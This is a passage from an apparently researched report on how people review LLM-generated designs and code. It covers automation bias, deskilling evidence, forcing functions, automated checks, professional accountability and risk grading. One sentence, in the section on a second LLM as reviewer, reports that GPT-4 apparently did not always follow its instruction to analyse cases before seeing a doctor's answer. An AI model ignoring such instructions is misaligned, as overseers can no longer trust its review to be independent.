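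Extra review work may also be harder to notice in design than in software. Pull requests can wait in a queue, where a manager can see the delay, but a design workshop can end on schedule even when there is more to review. If a two-hour workshop used to cover 60 elements, the group had two minutes for each. With 44% more elements, it has 83 seconds, so each element gets less scrutiny. The people who know whether the design is right, such as the nurse and the receptionist, also have other jobs, so the design team can't simply assign them more review hours as a software firm can with its engineers.

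Some design review may already be moving into code review. In the Microsoft survey, 44% of respondents agreed that authors now discuss a design with them less before submitting code, and 20% disagreed. (The paper's text gives 56% and 15%, but its table lists those figures for a different question.) Interviewees said AI makes it quick to build a design and try it out. Reviewing the design with the code can work well when the reviewer can judge the result by running it. At the hospital, a programmer would review the doctor relation together with the finished code, and the staff who know about the joint clinics might not see it until the software is in use.

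## Whether reliance weakens the skill to review

Most people who review LLM drafts today learned to design before an LLM could do it for them. They may lose that skill if they stop designing, and newcomers may never gain it. The Brookings commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from such experts and may not continue once those experts are gone.

The worry is that people who accept drafts get less practice, so they come to know less about designs and catch fewer errors. A modest loss of skill could matter a lot. In the earlier 60-element example, a careful reviewer who catches 60% of the errors instead of 80% misses twice as many for the same hours of work.

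### Skill lost and skill never gained

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* takes from Berzin and Topol three terms for ways that relying on AI can harm doctors' skills. Deskilling is the erosion of an existing ability. Never-skilling is the failure to develop an ability because AI does the work through which people would have learned it. Mis-skilling is learning something false from the AI's mistakes.

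An analyst who drew class diagrams for ten years and now only approves them may lose the skill (deskilling). A graduate who has never drawn one may never acquire it (never-skilling). The graduate may also learn errors from the drafts (mis-skilling), such as believing that hospitals assign one doctor per appointment because every draft shows it. The analyst can compare their current skill with their earlier skill, but the graduate may not know that anything is missing. An architect with 20 years' experience of schools can face deskilling in school design and never-skilling in hospital design, where they are a newcomer.

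### Learning a new tool with AI

The clearest experiment on the first two steps is in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several jobs at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

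The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which ran the programme behind the study. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain an error, as reviewers do. It was smallest on reading code, which reviewers also need to do. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown in advance, so it is only suggestive. They offer a plausible explanation, which is that the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

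Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
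| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group that had no AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. But people chose how they worked, and those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn. The groups are also very small.

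The result in the last row is still a concern for designers who keep asking an LLM to check a design until it finds no more problems. Copying the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores either. Redrawing a generated diagram line by line may therefore teach little unless the person thinks about each line.

All of this took about an hour, and the participants had no particular reason to remember Trio afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which require less input from the user than a chat program does.

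### Studies of other tasks, from minutes to years

Even 15 minutes of AI help can lower people's performance once the help is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then took the AI away. In the better-controlled of their two fraction experiments, the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the group that never had AI. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% and skipped 13%, while people who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%.

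Missed practice and a reduced willingness to struggle are more likely explanations than forgetting, since people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Less willingness to struggle would matter for review, because checking 200 elements takes patience. But a fraction quiz taken for a flat fee is weak evidence about professionals.

A longer trial with professionals suggests the opposite. Autor (2025) registered the experiment, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which gave some lawyers an AI tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims, the sentences that define what an invention covers. Drafting claims is closer to writing requirements than doing fractions is. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that 133 lawyers at 11 firms took part for three months. In a final test without AI, those who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. If scores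 follow a bell curve, a typical AI user would score higher than about 63% of the control group.

The senior lawyers accounted for that advantage. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, adds that juniors showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either poor or good. The trial's researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes an experiment in which law students who used AI to pull legal materials together did better on a later task without it, although the researchers had expected to find harm.

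Yao's own study covers years instead of months, but it can't establish cause. Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked for patterns in their practice records that resemble AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, programmers who showed more of this pattern improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear link among those who reached contests that ban AI, and suggests that the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it as an aid. That is plausible, though Yao couldn't see who used AI.

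For newcomers, then, the second step depends heavily on whether the AI replaces their effort or supports it. A firm can't tell which is happening from the finished drafts alone, because either can lead to the same draft.

### Experienced doctors when the AI is off

The best-known evidence of skill loss in experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system, which is not an LLM, marks suspicious growths on the screen. It was on for some colonoscopies and off for others.

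The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

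A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

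The result is harder to interpret because doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the 28.4% found before it was introduced, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that weaker unaided work makes AI look more helpful than it is. A change in the patients would explain the lower rates both with and without AI at least as simply.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months seems too short for doctors to forget something they have practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, which sounds more like the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described in control rooms than like lost knowledge. If so, the problem might go away when the tool is removed.

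Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested roughly that in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
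| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues think the fall in the Polish doctors' performance may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work.

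This is reassuring but not conclusive. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of ordinary practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues likewise found no decline in performance when doctors worked without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes that result but notes that it came from a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system.

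Experts can lose skills after relying on automation for years. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had spent more than a decade using an automated, non-AI system. After they lost access to it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. Forgetting how to do a task is probably related to failing to notice when a machine does it wrong, though the two aren't quite the same.

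### Designers and architects

We found no design study that measures how well people review without AI after using it for a long time. The closest is *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 students from various disciplines sketched a laboratory building, then revised it using either an AI image generator or a website of real buildings. Judges saw no overall difference in quality. The AI group's confidence in their own creativity fell relative to the other group's. However, confidence is not a measure of skill, and the students did no later task without help.

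In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Tools on Design Thinking and Skills*, Mehta reports from practice that some designers struggled to describe what was wrong with an AI-generated layout, although they would have spotted the fault immediately in their own work. This may be a sign of fading skill, but it may also just be easier to find faults in a layout when you remember what you were trying to do.

CIC reports that 61% of architects in RIBA's 2026 survey agreed that AI will make it harder for early-career professionals to acquire essential skills and experience. One contributor said the tasks going to AI are the ones young people used to train on. These are predictions, and some come from people who trained that way themselves and may overrate it, but they do know which tasks they give to juniors.

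There may also be fewer juniors to train. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. AI may not be the only cause, but any drop in hiring means fewer juniors get practice at these firms.

### Which skills review still needs

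One fair objection is that reviewing is a separate skill, which people can learn without years of drawing diagrams. The nurse who knows about the joint clinics is the one who can find the error, though she has never drawn a class diagram. Some old skills also stop mattering. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their own way, and most drivers accept that tradeoff. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to have less need to remember syntax, and an analyst who forgets PlantUML's punctuation loses little when LLMs repair nearly all such mistakes.

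The reply works for the nurse only because somebody turned "1" into a sentence she could judge. The Pakistani trial of doctors trained in AI suggests that general lessons about AI don't replace knowledge of the subject either.

Shen and Tamkin list three skills that matter for overseeing AI-written code: reading it, diagnosing errors in it and understanding the concepts behind it. Design review needs close equivalents, plus some that have little to do with notation:

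- reading the notation exactly, for example knowing that deleting a clinic also deletes its "parts"
- following a real case through the design and explaining where it breaks
- knowing similar systems well enough to notice that the referral letter is missing
- having a sense of scale, so that an absurd price or dimension stands out
- knowing how the hospital works, or whom to ask

Drawing by hand probably helps most with the first two, but the programmers' experience may not carry over fully. Trio gave them an error message when they misunderstood it, and a class diagram doesn't. A beginner can draw "one doctor" by hand for years and not discover the mistake until a nurse objects. A junior analyst may therefore learn more from attending the workshop than from another month of drawing.

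## Ways to keep review effective, and who answers for the design

A reviewer can have all these skills and still not use them on a particular draft. Researchers have tested many changes to how people review AI output, though rarely with design models. They have done much less work on whether making a named person answer for the result helps.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, such as a delay or a rule that they must give their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with 199 online participants in *To Trust or to Think*. Each person looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

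In one version, people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked. In the comparison versions, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. The table covers only the meals that the AI got wrong.

| Version | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
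|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| AI suggestion with forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on these meals, but people still did much better without AI. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% right, versus 56% without it). These averages imply that forcing lowered scores by about five percentage points when the AI was right, which cancelled the gain. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong suggestion does more damage than rejecting a good one.

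People found the forcing versions more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the versions they liked and trusted most. Forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a firm that adopts it may help its most careful reviewers more than its careless ones.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage in having doctors give a diagnosis before seeing an LLM's. The trial randomly assigned 70 doctors to see GPT-4's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterward. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw GPT-4's answer first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

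The trial had no planted errors, though, and the LLM alone scored at least as well as either group, so following its advice usually helped. The trial shows that answering first doesn't automatically improve results, but it provides little evidence on whether answering first protects against wrong advice. More encouragingly, the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that doctors rarely changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing an LLM's suggestions.

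Answering first is slow in design, because an analyst who draws the whole hospital model before opening the LLM's version loses most of the time the LLM would have saved. A faster option is to answer first only for the elements where an error would do the most harm. The analyst could write down how many patients, doctors and clinics an appointment can have, then compare those numbers with the draft. This would expose the one-doctor error if the analyst knows about the joint clinics, but not if the analyst shares the LLM's assumption.

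*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends adding friction only where overreliance occurs, such as at a large generated change. It warns that a forcing step can improve the average result in an experiment but also get experienced reviewers into the habit of typing meaningless text to get past it.

### Questions, critiques and alternatives

Other designs let people see the draft but prompt them to challenge it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered short quizzes about the assumptions behind each plan's steps. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A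 third group did both, and a control group did neither.

The abstract says the assumption quizzes "most effectively reduced overreliance", but none of the three groups did significantly better than the control group. The quizzes beat only the what-if questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people with the quizzes had about half the control group's odds of judging a plan correctly. Without that adjustment, the quiz group was the most accurate, and the paper doesn't explain the contradiction. The experiment is therefore weak support for either exercise.

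Interviews with 12 other people were more positive, and only one preferred to work without prompts. Participants often went back to the source material while answering, even if they had barely looked at it before. A question could therefore be useful just because it gets the analyst to reread the hospital's description.

Simpler changes to an LLM's answers also have mixed effects. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three with 400 people who answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Some saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the answer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance without the answer. These changes reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people reject more good advice. The disclaimer improved the balance between these two errors only on the logic questions, and people took significantly longer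 when the answer was left out. Everyone had answered alone before seeing the advice, so any benefit was in addition to whatever they gained by answering first.

An LLM can also write critiques of its own suggestions. In *It makes you think* (2025), 24 people drew up shortlists with an AI that added critiques and alternatives. The study found signs of more critical thinking in what people said and did, but it didn't measure whether they made fewer mistakes.

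*FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to professional design. It describes a program that shows the drawbacks of an idea, then possible fixes, then the drawbacks of those fixes. In one example, a designer considers cleaning laundry with a lemon spray. The program lists the risk that the spray may leave dirt behind and suggests adding ultrasound, and the designer adds her own concern about discoloured fabric. Design and engineering professionals produced ideas that experts rated higher when using this program than when using a ChatGPT-style baseline. However, the controlled study had only 20 participants, and better ideas don't show that the program helps people find errors.

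The same approach could still help with the hospital draft. The program could show two versions of the doctor relation, captioned "This version cannot record a visit with two doctors" and "This version needs a rule for who is responsible". The choice would then be hard to overlook, even for a nurse who can't read multiplicities. Somebody would have to select which relations to show this way, because 212 such choices would be too many for any workshop.

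### Checks that software can do

Software doesn't get tired, so it can take over checks that people do badly. Gower, Henshaw and Ji (2026), in *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (model-based systems engineering), give an example from a public SysML model of the Apollo 11 mission. The model requires at least 34.5 meganewtons of thrust at liftoff, but it specifies five engines of 6.77 meganewtons each, for a total of only 33.85. Nothing in the model compares the two figures. Once an engineer has recorded that the engines' combined thrust must meet the requirement, a program could make the comparison every time somebody saves the file.

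Gower and colleagues propose eight rules that a program would apply before accepting a change to a design model:

1. Every important value has a recorded source, and a number without a derivation carries an "unresolved" mark.
2. Every such value has a label from a fixed list, which separates assumptions from verified results.
3. Anyone who downgrades a label gives a name, a date and a reason.
4. Safety-critical elements have a full history and a working link to evidence.
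5. An AI's contribution identifies the AI and waits in quarantine.
6. A reviewer other than the proposer approves it, though low-risk changes can pass under a standing policy with spot checks.
7. No value depends on itself.
8. Every identifier points to exactly one element.

In the hospital draft, these rules would require the LLM to label "any number of clinics per doctor" as an assumption. The label would stand in for the question mark a careful analyst might have left. But the LLM could satisfy the rules for "one doctor per appointment" by citing the description as its source.

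Nobody has built this system yet. Gower and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can't detect a wrong meaning or a reviewer who approves without reading. They point out that earlier schemes for tracing requirements failed because the people who did the extra work didn't benefit from it. They would have the AI write most of the records, which reduces the work but means that an LLM supplies the evidence about its own reliability.

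Missing elements remain a problem, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution in a tool for hazard analysis, which looks for ways that a system's actions could cause harm. For each action, a program creates a blank entry for each of four types of hazard, and the LLM must either fill it or explain why it doesn't apply. The LLM therefore can't skip an entry without explanation, but if it leaves out an entire action, the program creates no entries for that action.

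The tool also will not produce a PDF or send an email while its automatic checks report errors, such as vague wording or a citation of an unverified standard. An engineer can override the block with a written justification. The checks cover wording and structure, so a hazard that is clearly worded but wrong will pass.

Each kind of software check leaves different errors for people to find.

| Check | What it could catch at the hospital | What it would miss |
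|---|---|---|
| Parser | A missing quotation mark | Any error in valid notation |
| Consistency checker | One diagram requires a doctor, and another allows an appointment without one | A mistake that appears in both diagrams |
| Simulation or model checking | A cancelled appointment that becomes an attended one | A situation that nobody thought to test |
| Rules on what may enter the model | A number with no source | A number whose source is incomplete |

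Software could also extract design models from finished AI-written programs so that people can see what the code assumes, as Cito and Bork (2025) suggest in *Lost in Code Generation*. Such a model might show that a program calls a paid service before checking whether the user has a subscription. This may be an error or a deliberate free trial, so Cito and Bork treat any rule the software infers as a guess until a person or an official policy confirms it.

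### Smaller drafts and traceable reasons

Reviewers of AI-written drafts often have to work out what each part is for before they can judge whether it is right. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), practitioners blame this for much of the difficulty of reviewing AI-written code, and one called reviewing 5,000 lines of it after the fact "miserable".

Splitting a design into smaller drafts should make review more effective. In the earlier 60-element example, a careful review took 150 minutes, far longer than most people can concentrate fully. Five drafts of 12 elements would take 30 minutes each to review. The total time is the same, but an early correction can prevent later errors. If a nurse mentions joint clinics during the first review, the LLM won't build the billing and calendar parts on the assumption of one doctor. The drawbacks are more interruptions and a greater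 risk that the parts contradict each other, though a consistency checker can reduce that risk. The case for smaller drafts still rests mostly on reasoning like this, so it needs to be tested in a trial with planted errors.

Reasons attached to a draft can help the reviewer, but they can also make errors more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on medical questions before and after they saw an LLM's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the answer had a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong adopted the LLM's correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But doctors who had been right resisted its wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't.

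The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have rated a source as supportive because they already believed the answer. The questions with supporting citations may also have differed from the others. Even so, a drop from 92% to 35% is a strong reason not to treat citations as a safeguard.

The most useful note on a design may be one that marks what hasn't been confirmed. A link from "one doctor" to the hospital's description would be accurate but misleading, because the reviewer could think the hospital had confirmed the number. With the note "Inferred from the description; nobody at the hospital has confirmed it", the reviewer would know whom to ask. Once somebody has confirmed the number, their name and the date could replace the note.

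### A second LLM as reviewer

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human reviewers can't keep up.

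These firms may still use human review, since 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. 74% also said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying flags catches false alarms but not errors the AI reviewer missed, so people who read only the flagged parts risk errors of omission.

A second LLM costs little to run and can compare every element with every other diagram. Its main weakness is that it may make the same mistakes as the LLM that wrote the draft. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs. On one set of test questions, when two LLMs were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate LLMs had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using a reviewer from another vendor therefore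 helps less than it seems to, just as adding people who share a blind spot helps little.

Agreement between answers can also give people false confidence. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), some participants became more confident because ChatGPT had given them the same answer several times. When ChatGPT was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases.

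The order of work matters for an LLM reviewer as well. In their trial, Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. The transcripts suggested that it didn't always comply, and that the doctor's answer influenced its analysis. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether LLMs that look for security flaws in code rely too much on reassurance from other software, and whether committing to an answer first helps them as it can help people.

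It is safer to give the second LLM only the hospital's description, have it draw its own diagram, and let a program list the differences between the two diagrams. If one diagram allows several doctors and the other doesn't, the analyst knows what to ask. If both have one doctor, the analyst has learned very little, because neither LLM was told about the joint clinics. The second reviewer needs new information, such as last month's appointments, to find that error.

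### Planted errors and training

Airport security has long used planted errors to keep screeners alert. Software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, so screeners see targets more often and managers can measure how many they catch.

A design team could do the same. Suppose someone plants five errors in a draft, and the reviewer finds four of them along with eight real ones. If the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, the reviewer catches about 80%. So the draft had about ten real errors, and about two remain. This estimate is very rough, because finding four out of five is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. A firm would have to combine results from many reviews to estimate the catch rate well. This rate is the *d* in the earlier rule for when to check.

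Planted errors take time to create and remove, and any that are left in become real errors in the design. They also test only for mistakes that the analyst planting them can think of. The analyst can reverse a multiplicity to test whether a colleague reads the notation, but can't leave out joint clinics as a test without already knowing that they exist.

Training can also expose reviewers to the tool's errors. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen failures later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

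Experiencing failure may therefore work better than being warned about it. The Pakistani doctors had completed a course on AI, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. A firm could show new analysts errors that got past its own review, starting with those in drafts that looked perfect. This costs little, though the firm has to keep a record of those errors.

### Whether accountability makes people check

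The best-known evidence on accountability comes from the same line of research as the cockpit experiments. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students they would have to justify their performance in the simulated flight. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. The goal matters because a person who must answer for speed has little reason to check more.

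Mosier and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may simply be more careful people. Professionals may also feel accountable already, so that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

The students expected that they would soon have to explain their actions to someone who knew what they had done, but a designer may not hear about an error for years, if ever. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, and 24% said theirs track no measures of code review. Whatever its policy says, an organisation can't hold anyone to account for accuracy if it doesn't trace the errors that get past review.

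People also disagree about who should be accountable. LeadDev asked about a case in which one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system releases it. Of the respondents, 48% said the person who requested the change was accountable, and 14% said the person who approved it was. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that his firm ships most low-risk changes without human review but tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must then have a human review their work until their record improves. This policy ties accountability to accuracy, but the only evidence that it works is the word of CodeRabbit, which sells automated review.

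### Responsible charge and professional rules

In the United States, licensed engineers answer for designs under a rule called responsible charge. State laws generally define it as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. An engineer who seals a set of plans confirms that they had this control and accepts legal responsibility.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets the rule strictly. Its position statement on responsible charge says the engineer must take part from conception to completion. Reviewing documents that someone else prepared doesn't qualify if the engineer wasn't involved in developing them. Under a literal reading, an engineer who receives a finished design from an LLM, reads every page carefully and seals it could still break the rule. To comply, the engineer would have to make the main decisions or direct the people and tools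 that work them out.

NSPE's ethics board applied this to AI in a 2024 case. An engineer had used an AI drafting tool for design plans and given the result only a high-level review. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board decided that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge, though it did not object to the tool itself. It also found no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly holds that AI can't be accountable and can't replace the judgement of the engineer in responsible charge.

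British surveyors have had more detailed rules since March 2026, when the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors' mandatory standard on AI took effect. It requires firms to keep a register of AI risks and tell clients in advance when they will use AI for important work. Surveyors must record why they consider an AI output reliable if it has a material effect on their service. When there are too many outputs to assess individually, the standard allows random sampling, which the earlier arithmetic showed is much better for detecting a bad batch than for confirming a good one.

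These rules apply to members of licensed or chartered professions. The analyst who draws the hospital's class diagram usually doesn't need a licence or put a professional seal on the work, so any duty to check it comes from the employer or the contract.

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it, stop it and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

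Most LLM design tools fall outside these duties because the Act defines high risk by a system's use. The high-risk list includes AI that ranks emergency patients for treatment, but it normally doesn't cover an LLM that drafts the class diagram for ordinary booking software, even if the finished software causes harm.

The duties also haven't started. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

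### Grading uses by risk

In the meantime, engineers can grade each use of an LLM in design and match the checking to the grade. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading by how independently the LLM acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

The LLM's independence has four levels. At level 0, it only improves what a person has written. At level 1, it suggests changes, and a person must approve each one. At level 2, it completes a task by itself while a person monitors it, and at level 3, people use its output without oversight. Harm can be low, medium or high, and the risk level depends on both independence and harm.

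| Risk | Typical use | What the scheme asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Finding or tidying documents | Normal quality management and a plausibility check by a person |
| Low | Checking requirements for consistency, assisting design review | Continuous monitoring |
| Medium | Generating requirements, design proposals or test cases | Explicit validation, with a person confirming that the result is correct |
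| High | Setting control logic or other safety-related parts without review | Extensive validation, a fallback, and a person able to intervene |

The hospital draft would probably count as medium risk, so someone would have to validate it before programmers used it. It would count as higher risk if an agent could change the live database directly.

The scheme's weakness is that it assumes human oversight works. For example, Otten and colleagues rate an LLM that checks requirements and proposes new wording as low risk because the user must approve every change, so any problem is "detected immediately". But a user who approves everything without reading has in effect moved the tool from level 1 to level 3, while its official grade stays the same. A firm could correct for this by grading the tool on how people use it, for example by measuring how many planted errors they reject. Otten and colleagues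 say that the scheme still needs validation.

Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, add a third question, about how observable the generated work is. This is useful for design models because a typing error in a class diagram and a missing joint clinic could both come from a level 2 tool, but only the typing error is visible on the page.

### A signature without time to check

All of these rules rely on a person to approve the work, but that person may not have time to review it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the person nearest the machine takes the blame and protects the organisation that built or deployed it.

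The 60-element example shows how far this objection holds. Each escaped error took 60 minutes of work, but only 10 of those minutes fell on the analyst, who therefore did best by using the draft unread. If signing the design makes the analyst bear all 60 minutes, the signature works as intended: careful review becomes the analyst's best choice, and the number of escaped errors falls from 6 to 1.2.

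If the analyst has only an hour, careful review is impossible because it takes more than three hours including repairs. The best remaining choice is to skim, which lets 4.2 errors escape. The signature still prevents 1.8 errors, compared with 4.8 when the analyst has enough time. A signature without enough time therefore does more than assign blame, but it loses more than half of its benefit, and the signer answers for errors that nobody could have found in an hour.

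This assumes that pressure doesn't make the signer's work worse, but it might. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that adding a forcing step without moving an impossible deadline can leave less time to think about the cases that matter most. Many developers in the Microsoft survey already reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Harsher penalties would give such reviewers more reason to check but no more time to do it.

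The objection is weaker where the signer can refuse. An engineer in responsible charge can withhold the seal, and the client then can't build. This power depends on the engineer's employer respecting it, and it is much weaker if a colleague will sign instead. Article 26 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be given authority and support, but it doesn't mention giving them time.

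An organisation can show the limits of a sign-off by recording what it covers. At the hospital, the sign-off could state that the analyst checked the ten costliest relations with clinic staff, that software compared the diagrams, and that nobody has reviewed the other elements. The manager who set the deadline would countersign the unreviewed part.
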